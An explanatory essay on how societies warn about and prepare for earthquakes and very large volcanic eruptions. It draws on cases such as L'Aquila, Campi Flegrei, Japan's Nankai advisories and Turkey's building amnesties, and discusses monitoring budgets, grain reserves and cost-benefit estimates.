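A swarm of small earthquakes began around L'Aquila, in central Italy, in the months before April 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting earthquakes from radon gas measurements. In late March he alarmed people in the nearby town of Sulmona, but no large earthquake followed there.

On 31 March the Civil Protection Department brought its commission on major risks to L'Aquila. The department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had described the meeting in a tapped telephone call as a media operation to reassure the public. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi told the meeting that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. But in a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told viewers that scientists saw no danger because the small shocks were releasing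 energy. He also agreed when the interviewer suggested a glass of wine.

The idea that a swarm of small earthquakes can safely release a fault's energy was wrong. One magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases as much energy as about 2,800 of magnitude 4, and a swarm slightly raises the chance of a large earthquake. At 3.32 in the morning on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter, accusing them of assessing the risk superficially and giving false reassurance. Many news reports wrongly said the charge was for failing to predict the earthquake. Families in the area traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong shock, and relatives testified that some victims had stayed inside because they had been reassured.

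In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in November 2015.

Thomas van Stiphout and colleagues calculated in 2010 that evacuating L'Aquila would not have been cost-effective because the probability of an earthquake was so low, and they suggested concentrating on the weakest buildings. That does not excuse the reassurance, because the calculation is different for a single household. Suppose there was a 0.1% chance of a damaging earthquake on a given night, and that it would kill 1% of the people in an old stone house. Each occupant's risk of death would be 1 in 100,000, so avoiding it would be worth €30 if a life is valued at €3 million. Some people would sleep in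 the car to avoid that risk and others would not. To choose, they needed an honest account of the odds. In most countries scientists are responsible for providing that, and officials decide on evacuations. At L'Aquila a public official announced a scientific conclusion that the scientists had not reached.

### Campi Flegrei

The ground at Campi Flegrei rises and sinks as pressure changes below, a process called bradyseism. It rose by almost two metres between 1982 and 1984, and about 40,000 people left Pozzuoli, but the volcano did not erupt. It last erupted in 1538. The present uplift began around 2005, and in 2012 officials raised the alert to yellow, the second of four levels, according to Il Sussidiario's *Campi Flegrei*.

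On 31 July 2026 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck near Naples, only 3 kilometres deep, reviving fears of another crisis like that of the 1980s, Reuters' *Magnitude 4.7 quake strikes near Italy’s Naples, causing outages and damage* (2026) reports. It was the strongest in the area for 40 years and injured 26 people, according to Xinhua's *Italy's civil protection says Naples-area quake injures 26* (2026). About 300 people left their homes at first. As inspectors found more unsafe buildings, the number grew to 4,607 by 8 September, according to NapoliTime's *Campi Flegrei, il suolo cresciuto di 4,6 metri dal 1950* (2026). Most arranged their own accommodation, and only 99 were staying in hotels.

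A government decree for the Campi Flegrei, in effect since 12 November, provides €1 billion over ten years, mostly from existing funds. Il Post's *Cosa prevede il piano di aiuti per i Campi Flegrei* (2026) reports that it pays up to €30,000 to repair a lightly damaged home and offers some owners money to buy a home outside the danger area instead. The mayor of Pozzuoli welcomed the ten-year timeframe but wanted more for local businesses, while the mayor of Bacoli objected that a special commissioner would weaken the local councils. Residents' committees called the decree insufficient, according to Cronaca Flegrea's *Decreto Campi Flegrei, i cittadini non ci stanno «Provvedimento insufficiente»* (2026).

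The decree deals mainly with earthquake damage, which is already happening. An eruption would cost far more. About 500,000 people live in the red zone, which would have to be evacuated, according to Protezione Civile's *The National Emergency Planning for volcanic risk in the Phlegraean Fields*. At €65 per person per day, evacuating them for one month would cost €975 million, nearly as much as the ten-year plan.

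So far the evidence does not point to an imminent eruption. Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026), issued on 1 December, reports uplift of about 10 millimetres a month since February and 34 centimetres in total since January 2025. The observatory found nothing to suggest a significant change in the short term, although the flow of carbon dioxide from the ground had increased at one site. Gas is dangerous even without an eruption, and in November il Giornale's *Emissioni letali* (2026) carried advice to keep away from the most hazardous places.

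Officials may have to skip alert levels, and a revision published in October 2025 lets them go straight to red from any level (Protezione Civile, 2025). The experts who reviewed it also proposed subdividing yellow and orange to describe the volcano's state more precisely. Finer levels should help because the alert has been at yellow for more than a decade, long enough for people to stop noticing it.

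### Japan's advisories

Japan has a formal system for acting on small probabilities. If a large earthquake strikes near the Nankai Trough, experts meet within hours and can issue an advisory or a stronger warning. Under the warning, people in the most exposed places evacuate before a possible further earthquake. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued the first advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki in the south-west.

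The forecasters relied on a count of past earthquakes. Of 1,437 worldwide of magnitude 7 or more, six (0.4%) had been followed within a week by a nearby earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. The official long-term probability, 60–90% or higher in 30 years, works out at roughly 0.1% in an average week, so the danger was several times greater than usual but still very small.

The government asked people to carry on with their lives, check their supplies and be ready to flee. But shoppers emptied shelves of water and rice, seaside towns closed beaches in the peak holiday week, trains slowed down and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip abroad. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, estimated the loss in travel spending at ¥196 billion, or about $1.3 billion. The advisory ended after a week with no larger earthquake.

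A 0.4% chance of the official worst-case toll of 298,000 means about 1,200 expected deaths. If each life saved is valued at $9 million, the advisory would have to prevent about 12% of those deaths to justify the $1.3 billion in lost travel spending. That seems a lot to expect from a week of extra vigilance, particularly as most possible earthquakes would kill far fewer people than the worst case. But that figure overstates the cost, because people spend much of the money later or elsewhere. Most of the loss also came from cancellations that the government had not asked for, so clearer instructions could keep most of the benefit at much lower cost.

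Rumours can be expensive too. In 2025 many tourists avoided Japan because a comic book had supposedly prophesied a disaster there that July. Kiuchi estimated the potential loss at ¥560 billion, nearly three times the figure for the advisory.

Japan has a separate system for its northern coast, which it first used in December 2025 after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori. Officials put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within a week at about 1%, and none came that week. News On Japan reports that the government opened a new national disaster management agency on 2 November 2026, days before the earthquake in Aichi.

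### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Officials often fear that people will ignore warnings after a false alarm. In laboratory experiments that the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described in 1984, volunteers reacted with less fear to a threatened electric shock after the experimenters had cancelled an earlier one. Evidence from real hazards is mixed, and most of it comes from American storms.

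Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed people on the Carolina coast who had faced two hurricanes in one summer, and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they left the second time. But Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths.

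Surveys about tornado warnings also conflict. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such relationship. Their respondents also overestimated the warnings' accuracy and had little idea how often warnings in their own county had been false alarms.

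Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) tested how false alarms affect decisions by asking volunteers to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. More false alarms made the volunteers somewhat less willing to follow the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than a modest cut in false alarms did.

False alarms therefore seem likely to have a small effect, at least when warnings are frequent. Their effect is much less clear for volcanoes. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, but the evacuation in Guadeloupe disrupted people's lives for months, and a false alarm on that scale could damage trust far more. But a town may face only one volcanic evacuation in a lifetime, so its residents may never have a later warning to ignore. The backlash may fall mainly on officials, as it did at Long Valley, and make their successors slower to act.

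### Warning of a super-eruption

All these problems would be worse before a super-eruption, because no instrument has recorded the run-up to one and nobody knows which signs would distinguish it from ordinary unrest. Guilherme Gualda and Stephen Sutton (2016) looked for indirect evidence in quartz crystals from Long Valley's super-eruption. They studied the crystals' outer rims, which they think grew as the magma began to lose pressure, and found that more than 70% of the rims had formed in less than a year. This suggests that the final stage was short, but it doesn't show what people at the surface would have noticed.

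The base rate is also far lower for a super-eruption than for an earthquake. Suppose ten large calderas are restless in a typical year, and that a super-eruption always comes from one of them. With a return period of 17,000 years, the chance that a particular restless caldera produces one that year is 1 in 170,000. A signal that multiplies this chance by 100 raises it to 1 in 1,700, or about 0.06%.

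Moving 5 million people away for a year at €65 a day each would cost about €119 billion. If half of them would otherwise die, and a life is again worth €3 million, the threshold probability is 1.6%. The signal would have to raise the estimated risk about 2,700 times, and experts could easily disagree over whether it had, because there are no past cases to calibrate it against.

Officials would probably start evacuating because of the risk of a smaller eruption, which is much more likely at any restless caldera and is reason enough to clear the nearest towns. They could then widen the evacuation zone, as officials did at Pinatubo, but they would have to extend it hundreds of kilometres and might have less than the ten weeks available there. Governments on other continents would face an easier decision because they would have nobody to evacuate. Delaying the sale of some stored grain costs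 so little that even a probability of a super-eruption well below 1% could justify it.

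## What has been built and planned for earthquakes and very large eruptions

A well-built house protects the people inside it whenever an earthquake comes, so people can prepare for earthquakes without predicting them. Engineers have spent a century working out how to build such houses, and most exposed countries now require them by law. Preparations for a very large eruption are far less advanced. Much of the harm would come from failed harvests, possibly on the other side of the world, which building rules can't prevent.

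### Haiti and Chile in 2010

On 12 January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti. Estimates of the death toll range from under 100,000 to the government's figure of 316,000. Six weeks later a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy and killed about 525 people, many of them in the tsunami that followed.

The difference in energy exaggerates the contrast. Haiti's fault broke about 25 kilometres from the capital, Port-au-Prince, while the epicentre in Chile was about 100 kilometres from Concepción, the nearest large city. The shaking in the two cities was broadly similar in intensity, though it lasted much longer in Chile.

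Haiti had no enforced national building code, and many homes had heavy concrete roofs resting on thin columns and weak blocks. Chile had tightened its building rules after earlier disasters, including the magnitude 9.5 earthquake of 1960, and its law makes a building's original owner, usually the developer, liable for structural defects for years afterwards. Of the thousands of taller buildings built in Chile since 1985, only a handful collapsed, including a 15-storey block in Concepción where eight people died.

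Chile was also more than ten times as rich per person as Haiti, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the rules. A better test comes from Mashiki, a Japanese town that two strong earthquakes hit in April 2016. Engineers surveyed the wooden buildings in its centre, which had all been shaken about equally. About 28% of those built before Japan's 1981 code had collapsed, compared with 9% of those built between 1981 and 2000, and 2% of those built after the rules changed again in 2000. Some of the gap may be because the older buildings had had more time to rot, but a gap this large is hard to explain by age alone.

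### Corruption and hidden steel

An earthquake pushes a building sideways. Making every building strong enough to resist the full push would be very expensive, so engineers design for part of it and rely on the frame to bend without breaking. In simplified form, the American rule is

V = S × W ÷ R

where V is the sideways force the frame must resist, W is the building's weight, S is the expected shaking as a fraction of gravity and R is an allowance for the frame's ability to bend. If S is 1 and R is 8, the value for the toughest frames, the engineer designs for a force of only one eighth of the building's weight. In a strong earthquake the frame bends out of shape. The owner may have to demolish the building, but the people inside should get out alive.

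A concrete frame can bend like this only if its columns contain enough steel, including closely spaced hoops around the main bars. The finished concrete hides the hoops. A builder who leaves them out saves money, and the building may stand for decades before an earthquake exposes the fraud. Inspectors can check the steel before the concrete is poured, but a builder can bribe them.

In *Corruption Kills* (2011), Nicholas Ambraseys and Roger Bilham looked for the effect of corruption on earthquake deaths. Because poor countries generally score worse on corruption indexes, the two researchers identified countries that seemed more corrupt than their income would predict. They found that 83% of deaths from collapsing buildings in earthquakes over the previous 30 years occurred in countries that were both poor and unusually corrupt for their income.

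That figure suggests that corruption makes earthquakes deadlier, but it has weaknesses. The index measures how corrupt people think a country's public sector is, and building inspectors are a small part of that sector. Haiti accounts for a large share of the deaths, so a single earthquake strongly affects the result. The figure also has to be compared with the share of people exposed to strong shaking who live in such countries. If that share were also 83%, the death toll would not be evidence that corruption increases deaths.

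### Turkey's amnesties

Turkey had modern building rules. After an earthquake near Izmit killed more than 17,000 people in 1999, the government tightened inspection, and it updated the building code in 2007 and 2018. But private firms inspected the buildings, and until 2019 developers chose and paid their own inspectors.

Turkish governments have also repeatedly pardoned illegal buildings. Under the 2018 amnesty, the owner of a building that broke planning or construction rules could pay a fee to make it legal. No engineer had to examine it, and the law left its earthquake safety to the owner. Officials issued millions of certificates.

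On 6 February 2023, earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 struck southern Turkey, killing more than 53,000 people there and thousands more in Syria. Pelin Pınar Giritlioğlu of the Turkish Chamber of Urban Planners estimated that up to 75,000 buildings in the affected area had received amnesties. There seems to be no published count of how many of these buildings collapsed, so the number of deaths the amnesties caused is unknown.

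Other explanations account for some of the damage. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said 98% of the collapsed buildings dated from before 1999, but newer blocks fell too, including a luxury development in Antakya that was about ten years old. In some places the shaking was stronger than the code required buildings to withstand. The mayor of Erzin, which had little damage and no reported deaths, credited his refusal to allow illegal building, while geologists pointed to the town's firmer ground.

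An amnesty removes the legal reason to strengthen or demolish a building, and it gives builders grounds to expect another pardon later. It can also win votes. At a 2019 election rally in Kahramanmaraş, close to where the 2023 earthquakes began, Erdoğan boasted that the amnesty had solved the problems of about 144,000 local people.

### What a dollar of prevention buys

*Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), by the American non-profit National Institute of Building Sciences, contains the most detailed estimates of what prevention saves. The estimates include avoided deaths, injuries and property damage.

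| Measure | Saved per dollar, earthquakes | Saved per dollar, all hazards studied |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting modern building codes, compared with those of about 1990 | $12 | $11 |
| Building to a higher standard than the code | $4 | $4 |
| Strengthening existing buildings | $13 | $4 |
| Projects paid for by federal grants | $3 | $6 |

These ratios come from models, because most of the earthquakes haven't happened yet. They are also averages, and the return depends heavily on where the building stands. If strengthening a house costs $5,000 and would save $100,000 in an earthquake that has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected saving is $1,000 a year. Over 50 years, at an interest rate of 2.2%, that is worth about $30,000 today, or six times the cost. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the saving is worth about $3,000, which is less than the work costs. Hazard maps matter partly because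 a national rule that ignored these differences would waste a lot of money.

Strengthening old buildings is politically harder than improving new ones, because the owner has to pay at once and the tenants get much of the benefit. Los Angeles nevertheless passed a rule in 2015 requiring owners to strengthen wooden apartment blocks with weak ground floors, often those with parking underneath. Sixteen people had died in one such building in the Northridge earthquake 21 years earlier. Owners have since strengthened most of the roughly 12,000 blocks the rule covers.

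### Who buys earthquake insurance

In California, insurers must offer earthquake cover to anyone who buys home insurance, but by recent estimates only 10% to 15% of insured homes have it, down from about a third in the mid-1990s. After Northridge, insurers paid out far more than expected and largely stopped selling new policies, so the state set up the California Earthquake Authority in 1996 to provide cover.

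Going without earthquake insurance can be reasonable. Policies have large deductibles, usually 5 to 25% of the insured value, which the owner must pay before the insurer covers anything. With a 15% deductible on a house insured for $500,000, the owner pays for the first $75,000 of damage. If the house has a 0.5% chance each year of $200,000 of damage, the average payout is 0.5% of $125,000, or $625 a year. An insurer has to charge well above that, because a large earthquake would bring thousands of claims on the same day. Mortgage lenders rarely require earthquake insurance, although many must require flood insurance in mapped flood zones.

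Nearly everyone in New Zealand is insured against earthquakes and some other natural hazards because public cover comes automatically with home fire insurance. Owners pay for it through a levy. Defaults had a similar effect on car insurance in New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

Insurance pays for rebuilding after an earthquake, but it prevents harm only if lower premiums give owners a reason to make their buildings safer. The California Earthquake Authority's discounts for strengthened older houses are meant to do this.

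### Which volcanoes have instruments

Protecting people near a volcano depends on a forecast, because ordinary houses cannot withstand the hot flows of gas and ash from a large eruption. Seismometers detect small earthquakes as magma cracks the rock, tiltmeters and satellites measure the ground swelling, and other instruments detect heat and escaping gas. In Nautilus' *Are We Ready for the Next Massive Volcano?*, Mike Cassidy says these signs often let scientists forecast an eruption days or weeks ahead, but scientists are much worse at forecasting its size. They might therefore see an M7 eruption coming but mistake it for an ordinary one.

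The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS, 2023) reports that only about 35% of the roughly 600 volcanoes that have erupted since 1500 have continuous monitoring on the ground. In the United States, about 70 of 161 active volcanoes are directly monitored, according to the Department of the Interior (2024). The University of Cambridge reports that only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and that only a third of those data reached the worldwide database on volcanic unrest. If the data were spread evenly across those eruptions, the database would cover about 9% of all eruptions since 1950.

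Even the 35% figure probably overstates protection against very large eruptions, because it leaves out volcanoes that have been quiet since 1500. In Live Science's *The world's 'hidden' volcanoes pose the greatest risk for global crisis*, Cassidy says that three-quarters of large eruptions come from volcanoes that have been quiet for at least a century. One was El Chichón in Mexico, which scientists began monitoring only after it erupted in 1982 and killed more than 2,000 people. Cassidy adds that researchers have published more studies of Mount Etna in Sicily than of all 160 volcanoes in Indonesia, the Philippines and Vanuatu combined.

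Volcano monitoring is limited partly by a lack of money, and *Overcoming financial limitations in global volcano monitoring* (2021) calls for fairer partnerships between richer and poorer countries. When Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai erupted in January 2022, the nearest seismometer was in Fiji, about 700 kilometres away.

### American budgets

Even a rich country can pass a law on volcano monitoring and then not fully fund it. In 2019 Congress told the USGS to build a national early warning system and authorised $55 million over five years. An authorisation only sets a limit, and Congress has to vote the money separately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System* (2025), the USGS never received the full amount and has warned that some or all of the 34 dangerous volcanoes it had chosen for better instruments may remain under-monitored.

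After their 2025 meetings, the system's official advisers, NVEWSAC, reported that two of the system's main parts, a 24-hour watch office and a research grant programme, had still received no funding. Observatory staff already respond to events at night, although it isn't formally their job. The national earthquake centre does some of this work, but its staff are less comfortable watching a volcano as the alert level rises.

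The USGS volcano programme as a whole received $33.3 million in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning System*, and $37.5 million in 2026, according to the Department of the Interior's *U.S. Geological Survey* (2026). The increase roughly matched inflation, and the 2026 amount is about 11 cents per American. The Trump administration asked for $29.5 million for 2027.

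It also asked to cut the earthquake programme from $94.9 million to $62.7 million. Most of that cut would fall on ShakeAlert, the West Coast's earthquake early warning system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS)* (2026). ShakeAlert had $34.9 million in 2026.

*FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that in June the House Appropriations Committee rejected the earthquake cut and proposed $38 million for ShakeAlert. The committee proposed $186 million in total for natural hazards, about 7% less than in 2026 but far more than the administration wanted. Congress had already rejected most of the similar cuts proposed for 2026, so the administration's request is a poor guide to what the USGS will get.

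### The comparison with asteroids

In 2022 Cassidy and Lara Mani contrasted the neglect of volcanoes with the hundreds of millions of dollars that governments spend each year on asteroids. Mani said that the impact of a kilometre-wide asteroid would affect the climate in a similar way to a giant eruption but is hundreds of times less likely. Astronomers estimate that such an asteroid hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, so M7 eruptions, at one every 1,200 years, are about 400 times as frequent.

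The United States still spends more on detecting asteroids than on monitoring volcanoes. In 2026 Congress gave $300 million to a single asteroid-hunting telescope, NEO Surveyor (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*), which is eight times the budget of the USGS volcano programme. The 2027 House bill would give the telescope another $283.7 million (American Geophysical Union, 2026).

But building a telescope is a temporary expense. NASA (2025) expected its spending on planetary defence to fall from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, after the telescope's planned launch. The 2028 figure would be about twice what the USGS now spends on volcanoes.

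The money also buys different things. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. Nobody can predict an eruption decades ahead or prevent one. However, astronomers have already found nearly all the asteroids a kilometre or more across, and none of those found is on course to hit the Earth this century. The new telescope will mainly look for smaller ones, which could destroy a city or a region.

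The comparison shows that governments are willing to pay for protection against something extremely rare. It doesn't show how they should divide additional money, which depends on how much harm that money would prevent. Cassidy's comparison with pandemics has the same limitation. *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes* (Gammon, 2022) quotes Cassidy as saying that pandemics get $10 billion a year while volcanoes get "next to nothing".

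### Watching from space

Satellites are the cheapest way to monitor volcanoes that have no instruments on the ground. Radar satellites can measure the ground rising by a few centimetres or less, even through cloud. But it has been difficult to get images of a particular volcano when they are needed, because space agencies have often charged for their best images or kept them for research.

Since 2014, CEOS has run a series of projects to share satellite images with volcano observatories. These led to a permanent programme, GVEWERS (Global Volcano Early Warning and Eruption Response from Space), which involves the space agencies of Italy, France, Argentina and Germany (Poland, Biggs and colleagues, 2026, *Steps toward a satellite-based global volcano monitoring and early warning system*). The programme aims to provide daily images of the most dangerous active volcanoes, weekly images of restless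 ones and at least one image a year of quiet ones (CEOS, *G-VEWERS*). Scientists used satellite data to follow unrest at Fentale in Ethiopia in 2024 and 2025 (Bagnardi, Poland and colleagues, 2026, *Facilitating Satellite-Based Monitoring of Volcanic Unrest and Eruptions Through Global Cooperation*).

The programme is still short of images. Between 40 and 50 volcanoes are erupting at any time, and Pritchard, Poland and colleagues (2026), in *What a difference a day makes*, estimate that only about 10% of them have detailed daily images. Covering every erupting and restless volcano daily would take about 17,000 images a year, and roughly 10,000 are available. The shortfall is about 19 images a day, which seems small for the world's space agencies to fill.

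Better monitoring would save lives near volcanoes. Tens of millions of people in South-East Asia live within 50 kilometres of one. Cassidy also wants "nowcasting", in which satellites measure an eruption as it happens and computers quickly work out where ash will fall, so that people know to clear their roofs. Measuring the sulphur in the first days would similarly give governments an early estimate of the cooling to come, though how they could respond would depend on their plans for food.

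### Feeding people after a failed harvest

Even a moderately large eruption can reduce harvests. Jonathan Proctor and colleagues (2018) estimated that the dimmer sunlight after the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo cut maize yields by about 9% and yields of soy, rice and wheat by about 5%. Tambora put roughly three times as much sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere as Pinatubo.

The world uses about 2.9 billion tonnes of cereals a year and usually has close to 0.9 billion tonnes in store. If harvests fell 10% short of normal use, these stores could in theory fill the gap for three years. With a 25% shortfall, they would last about 15 months. Livestock eat more than a third of all cereals, so people could also close much of the gap by raising fewer animals. On these figures, a repeat of Tambora need not cause a global famine.

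But China holds about half of the stores, and no agreement obliges any country to share. Regional reserves are far smaller. A group of East and South-East Asian countries has set aside 787,000 tonnes of rice for emergencies, about one day's supply for its members.

Larger grain reserves would be expensive if eruptions were the only reason for them. An extra month of the world's cereals, about 240 million tonnes, would cost $60 billion to buy at $250 a tonne. Keeping it would cost about $8 billion a year, with interest at 5% and storage at $20 a tonne. The expected loss of output from a repeat of Tambora is only about $3 billion a year, so the reserve would be worth its cost only if it also prevented deaths or helped in droughts and wars. It probably could do both, but a government would struggle to defend it as volcano policy.

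Rules on trade would cost much less and might do more good. If harvests fell by 10% everywhere and trade continued as normal, a country that grows half its grain and imports the rest would have 90% of its usual supply. If its suppliers banned exports to protect their own people, it would have 45%. Exporters restricted rice sales between 2006 and 2008 even though there was no serious shortage. Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that export restrictions and similar measures caused about 45% of the rise in world rice prices in that period. World Trade Organization rules allow temporary export bans during a critical food shortage, when importers most need the grain.

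Florian Jehn's *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* (September 2026) asks governments to deal with this in advance and makes three proposals.

- Countries should include huge eruptions, nuclear war and continent-wide blackouts in their national risk assessments.
- They should agree on trade rules for such an emergency before it happens.
- They should pay for pilot projects to find out which foods people can produce on a large scale with little sunlight or without fertiliser.

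The first costs almost nothing, but the assessments would have to cover failed harvests, which Britain's plans for an ash cloud do not. The second looks the most valuable but is also the hardest to maintain, because a government facing hungry voters would be tempted to break its promise. Governments might be more likely to keep a narrower promise. Members of the World Trade Organization agreed in 2022 not to block purchases for the UN's World Food Programme, and they could extend that agreement to purchases by the poorest importers.

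For the third, researchers have suggested seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from wood and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Jehn and colleagues (2024) modelled seaweed farming after a nuclear war and found that within 9 to 14 months it could in principle supply the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food, although its iodine content limits how much people can safely eat. Nobody has tried to expand production of any of these foods nearly that fast. They matter most for a super-eruption or a nuclear winter. After an M7 eruption, farmers could probably do more by planting hardier crops, and a pilot project could test that too.

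Researchers have begun some of this planning. The University of St Andrews planned a "wargame" at a conference in June 2026, in which scientists and historians would test today's food, trade and energy networks against a massive eruption. An exercise like this costs little and may show which decisions would have to come first, but the people who would make those decisions need to take part.

### Changing the eruption itself

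Cassidy and Mani also want research into weakening an eruption or its effects. Two ideas are to make the sulphur fall out of the air before it spreads around the world and to offset the cooling. Jan Fuglestvedt, Bjørn Samset and Keith Shine (2014) modelled the deliberate release of short-lived greenhouse gases after an eruption three times the size of Pinatubo. They found that this might reduce the cooling but would face serious practical and ethical problems. Somebody would have to make and store enormous amounts of gas for an eruption that might be centuries away. The gas would also warm some regions more than others, and governments would have to agree to this uneven warming within weeks.

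Work on magma is at an earlier stage. In 2009 engineers drilling for geothermal energy in Iceland accidentally hit magma about two kilometres down, and no eruption followed. Scientists now want to drill there on purpose and put instruments in or near the magma. They hoped to start in 2024 but postponed the start to 2026. Cassidy suggests the next step could be to learn whether releasing gas from magma makes it less explosive.

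Cooling the magma under a supervolcano is a much larger undertaking. A super-eruption involves at least 10¹⁵ kilograms of magma, and solidifying each kilogram means removing roughly 300,000 joules of heat, for a total of at least roughly 3 × 10²⁰ joules. Removing that heat at 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large power stations, would take around 1,000 years, even if no new magma arrived. Drilling into a restless volcano might also make things worse. None of these methods is close to protecting anyone, but small research projects could at least show which ones to abandon.

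### How much is worth spending?

Hans-Peter Plag and colleagues argued in *Extreme Geohazards* (2015) that the threat from the biggest eruptions would justify spending $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year on a global monitoring system. Even the lower figure is more than 13 times the budget of the USGS volcano programme.

If a life is worth $3 million, spending on that scale pays for itself when it saves an average of between about 170 and 1,170 lives a year. Some of those lives could be saved in ordinary eruptions. Melanie Auker and colleagues (2013) counted about 280,000 deaths from eruptions since 1600. Excluding the 60,000 they attribute to Tambora leaves about 540 a year. If good monitoring and evacuation plans prevented half of these, they would save 270 lives a year. That would justify the lower budget without counting any lives saved in M7 eruptions or super-eruptions.

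To justify the higher budget, monitoring would have to save another 900 lives a year on average, all of them in very large eruptions. If an M7 eruption happens once every 1,200 years, monitoring would have to save 1.1 million people each time. That is possible near a crowded volcano, but it is about ten times Tambora's estimated death toll. If the benefit came only from super-eruptions, monitoring would have to save 15 million people in each one, or between 5 million and 43 million using Rougier and colleagues' 95% range for the return period. Nobody knows whether so many people could leave in time, and monitoring would do little for those threatened by hunger on other continents.

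Another objection is that the money could save more people elsewhere. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best programmes against malaria and other common diseases save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $500 million would save 100,000 lives a year, hundreds of times as many as volcano monitoring would. The price would rise as those programmes ran out of people to reach, and money cut from a geological survey's budget would rarely go to malaria nets anyway. But the objection is still strong against any plan whose benefits depend on an event that happens once in 17,000 years.

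This argument is weaker against measures that governments also need for smaller eruptions. Instruments, evacuation plans and shared satellite images all helped at Pinatubo or would have helped at El Chichón. In 2021 officials on the Caribbean island of St Vincent moved 20,000 people to safety a day before La Soufrière began to explode. Food reserves and trade rules would also be useful in a bad drought. Only a few proposals, such as cooling magma or growing food almost without sunlight, are justified mainly by the largest catastrophes, and for now these need research funding rather than billions.

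The best-proven protections against climate change are ones that people use often. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The country then built shelters and a warning network, and in 2007 a cyclone of similar strength killed about 3,400. Cutting emissions brings no comparable local benefit. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires countries to submit plans for cutting emissions, but not to carry them out.

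| | Earthquakes | Very large eruptions | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Dense networks in rich countries; seconds of warning at best | Continuous ground monitoring at about 35% of volcanoes that have erupted since 1500 | Worldwide measurements from land, sea and space, some now at risk from budget cuts |
| Binding rules | Building codes in most exposed countries, often badly enforced | A US monitoring law without full funding; no trade rules for a volcanic winter | A duty to submit national plans, but not to meet them; binding targets in some countries |
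| Money | Mostly private, as part of construction costs; $94.9 million for the US federal programme in 2026 | $37.5 million for the US federal programme in 2026, nearly all justified by smaller eruptions | $28–32 billion in international public money for adaptation in 2024, about a tenth of the need |
| Tested results | In Mashiki, 2% of the newest wooden buildings collapsed, compared with 28% of the oldest | Successful evacuations before smaller eruptions; no test against worldwide crop failure | Far fewer cyclone deaths in Bangladesh; global emissions not yet falling |
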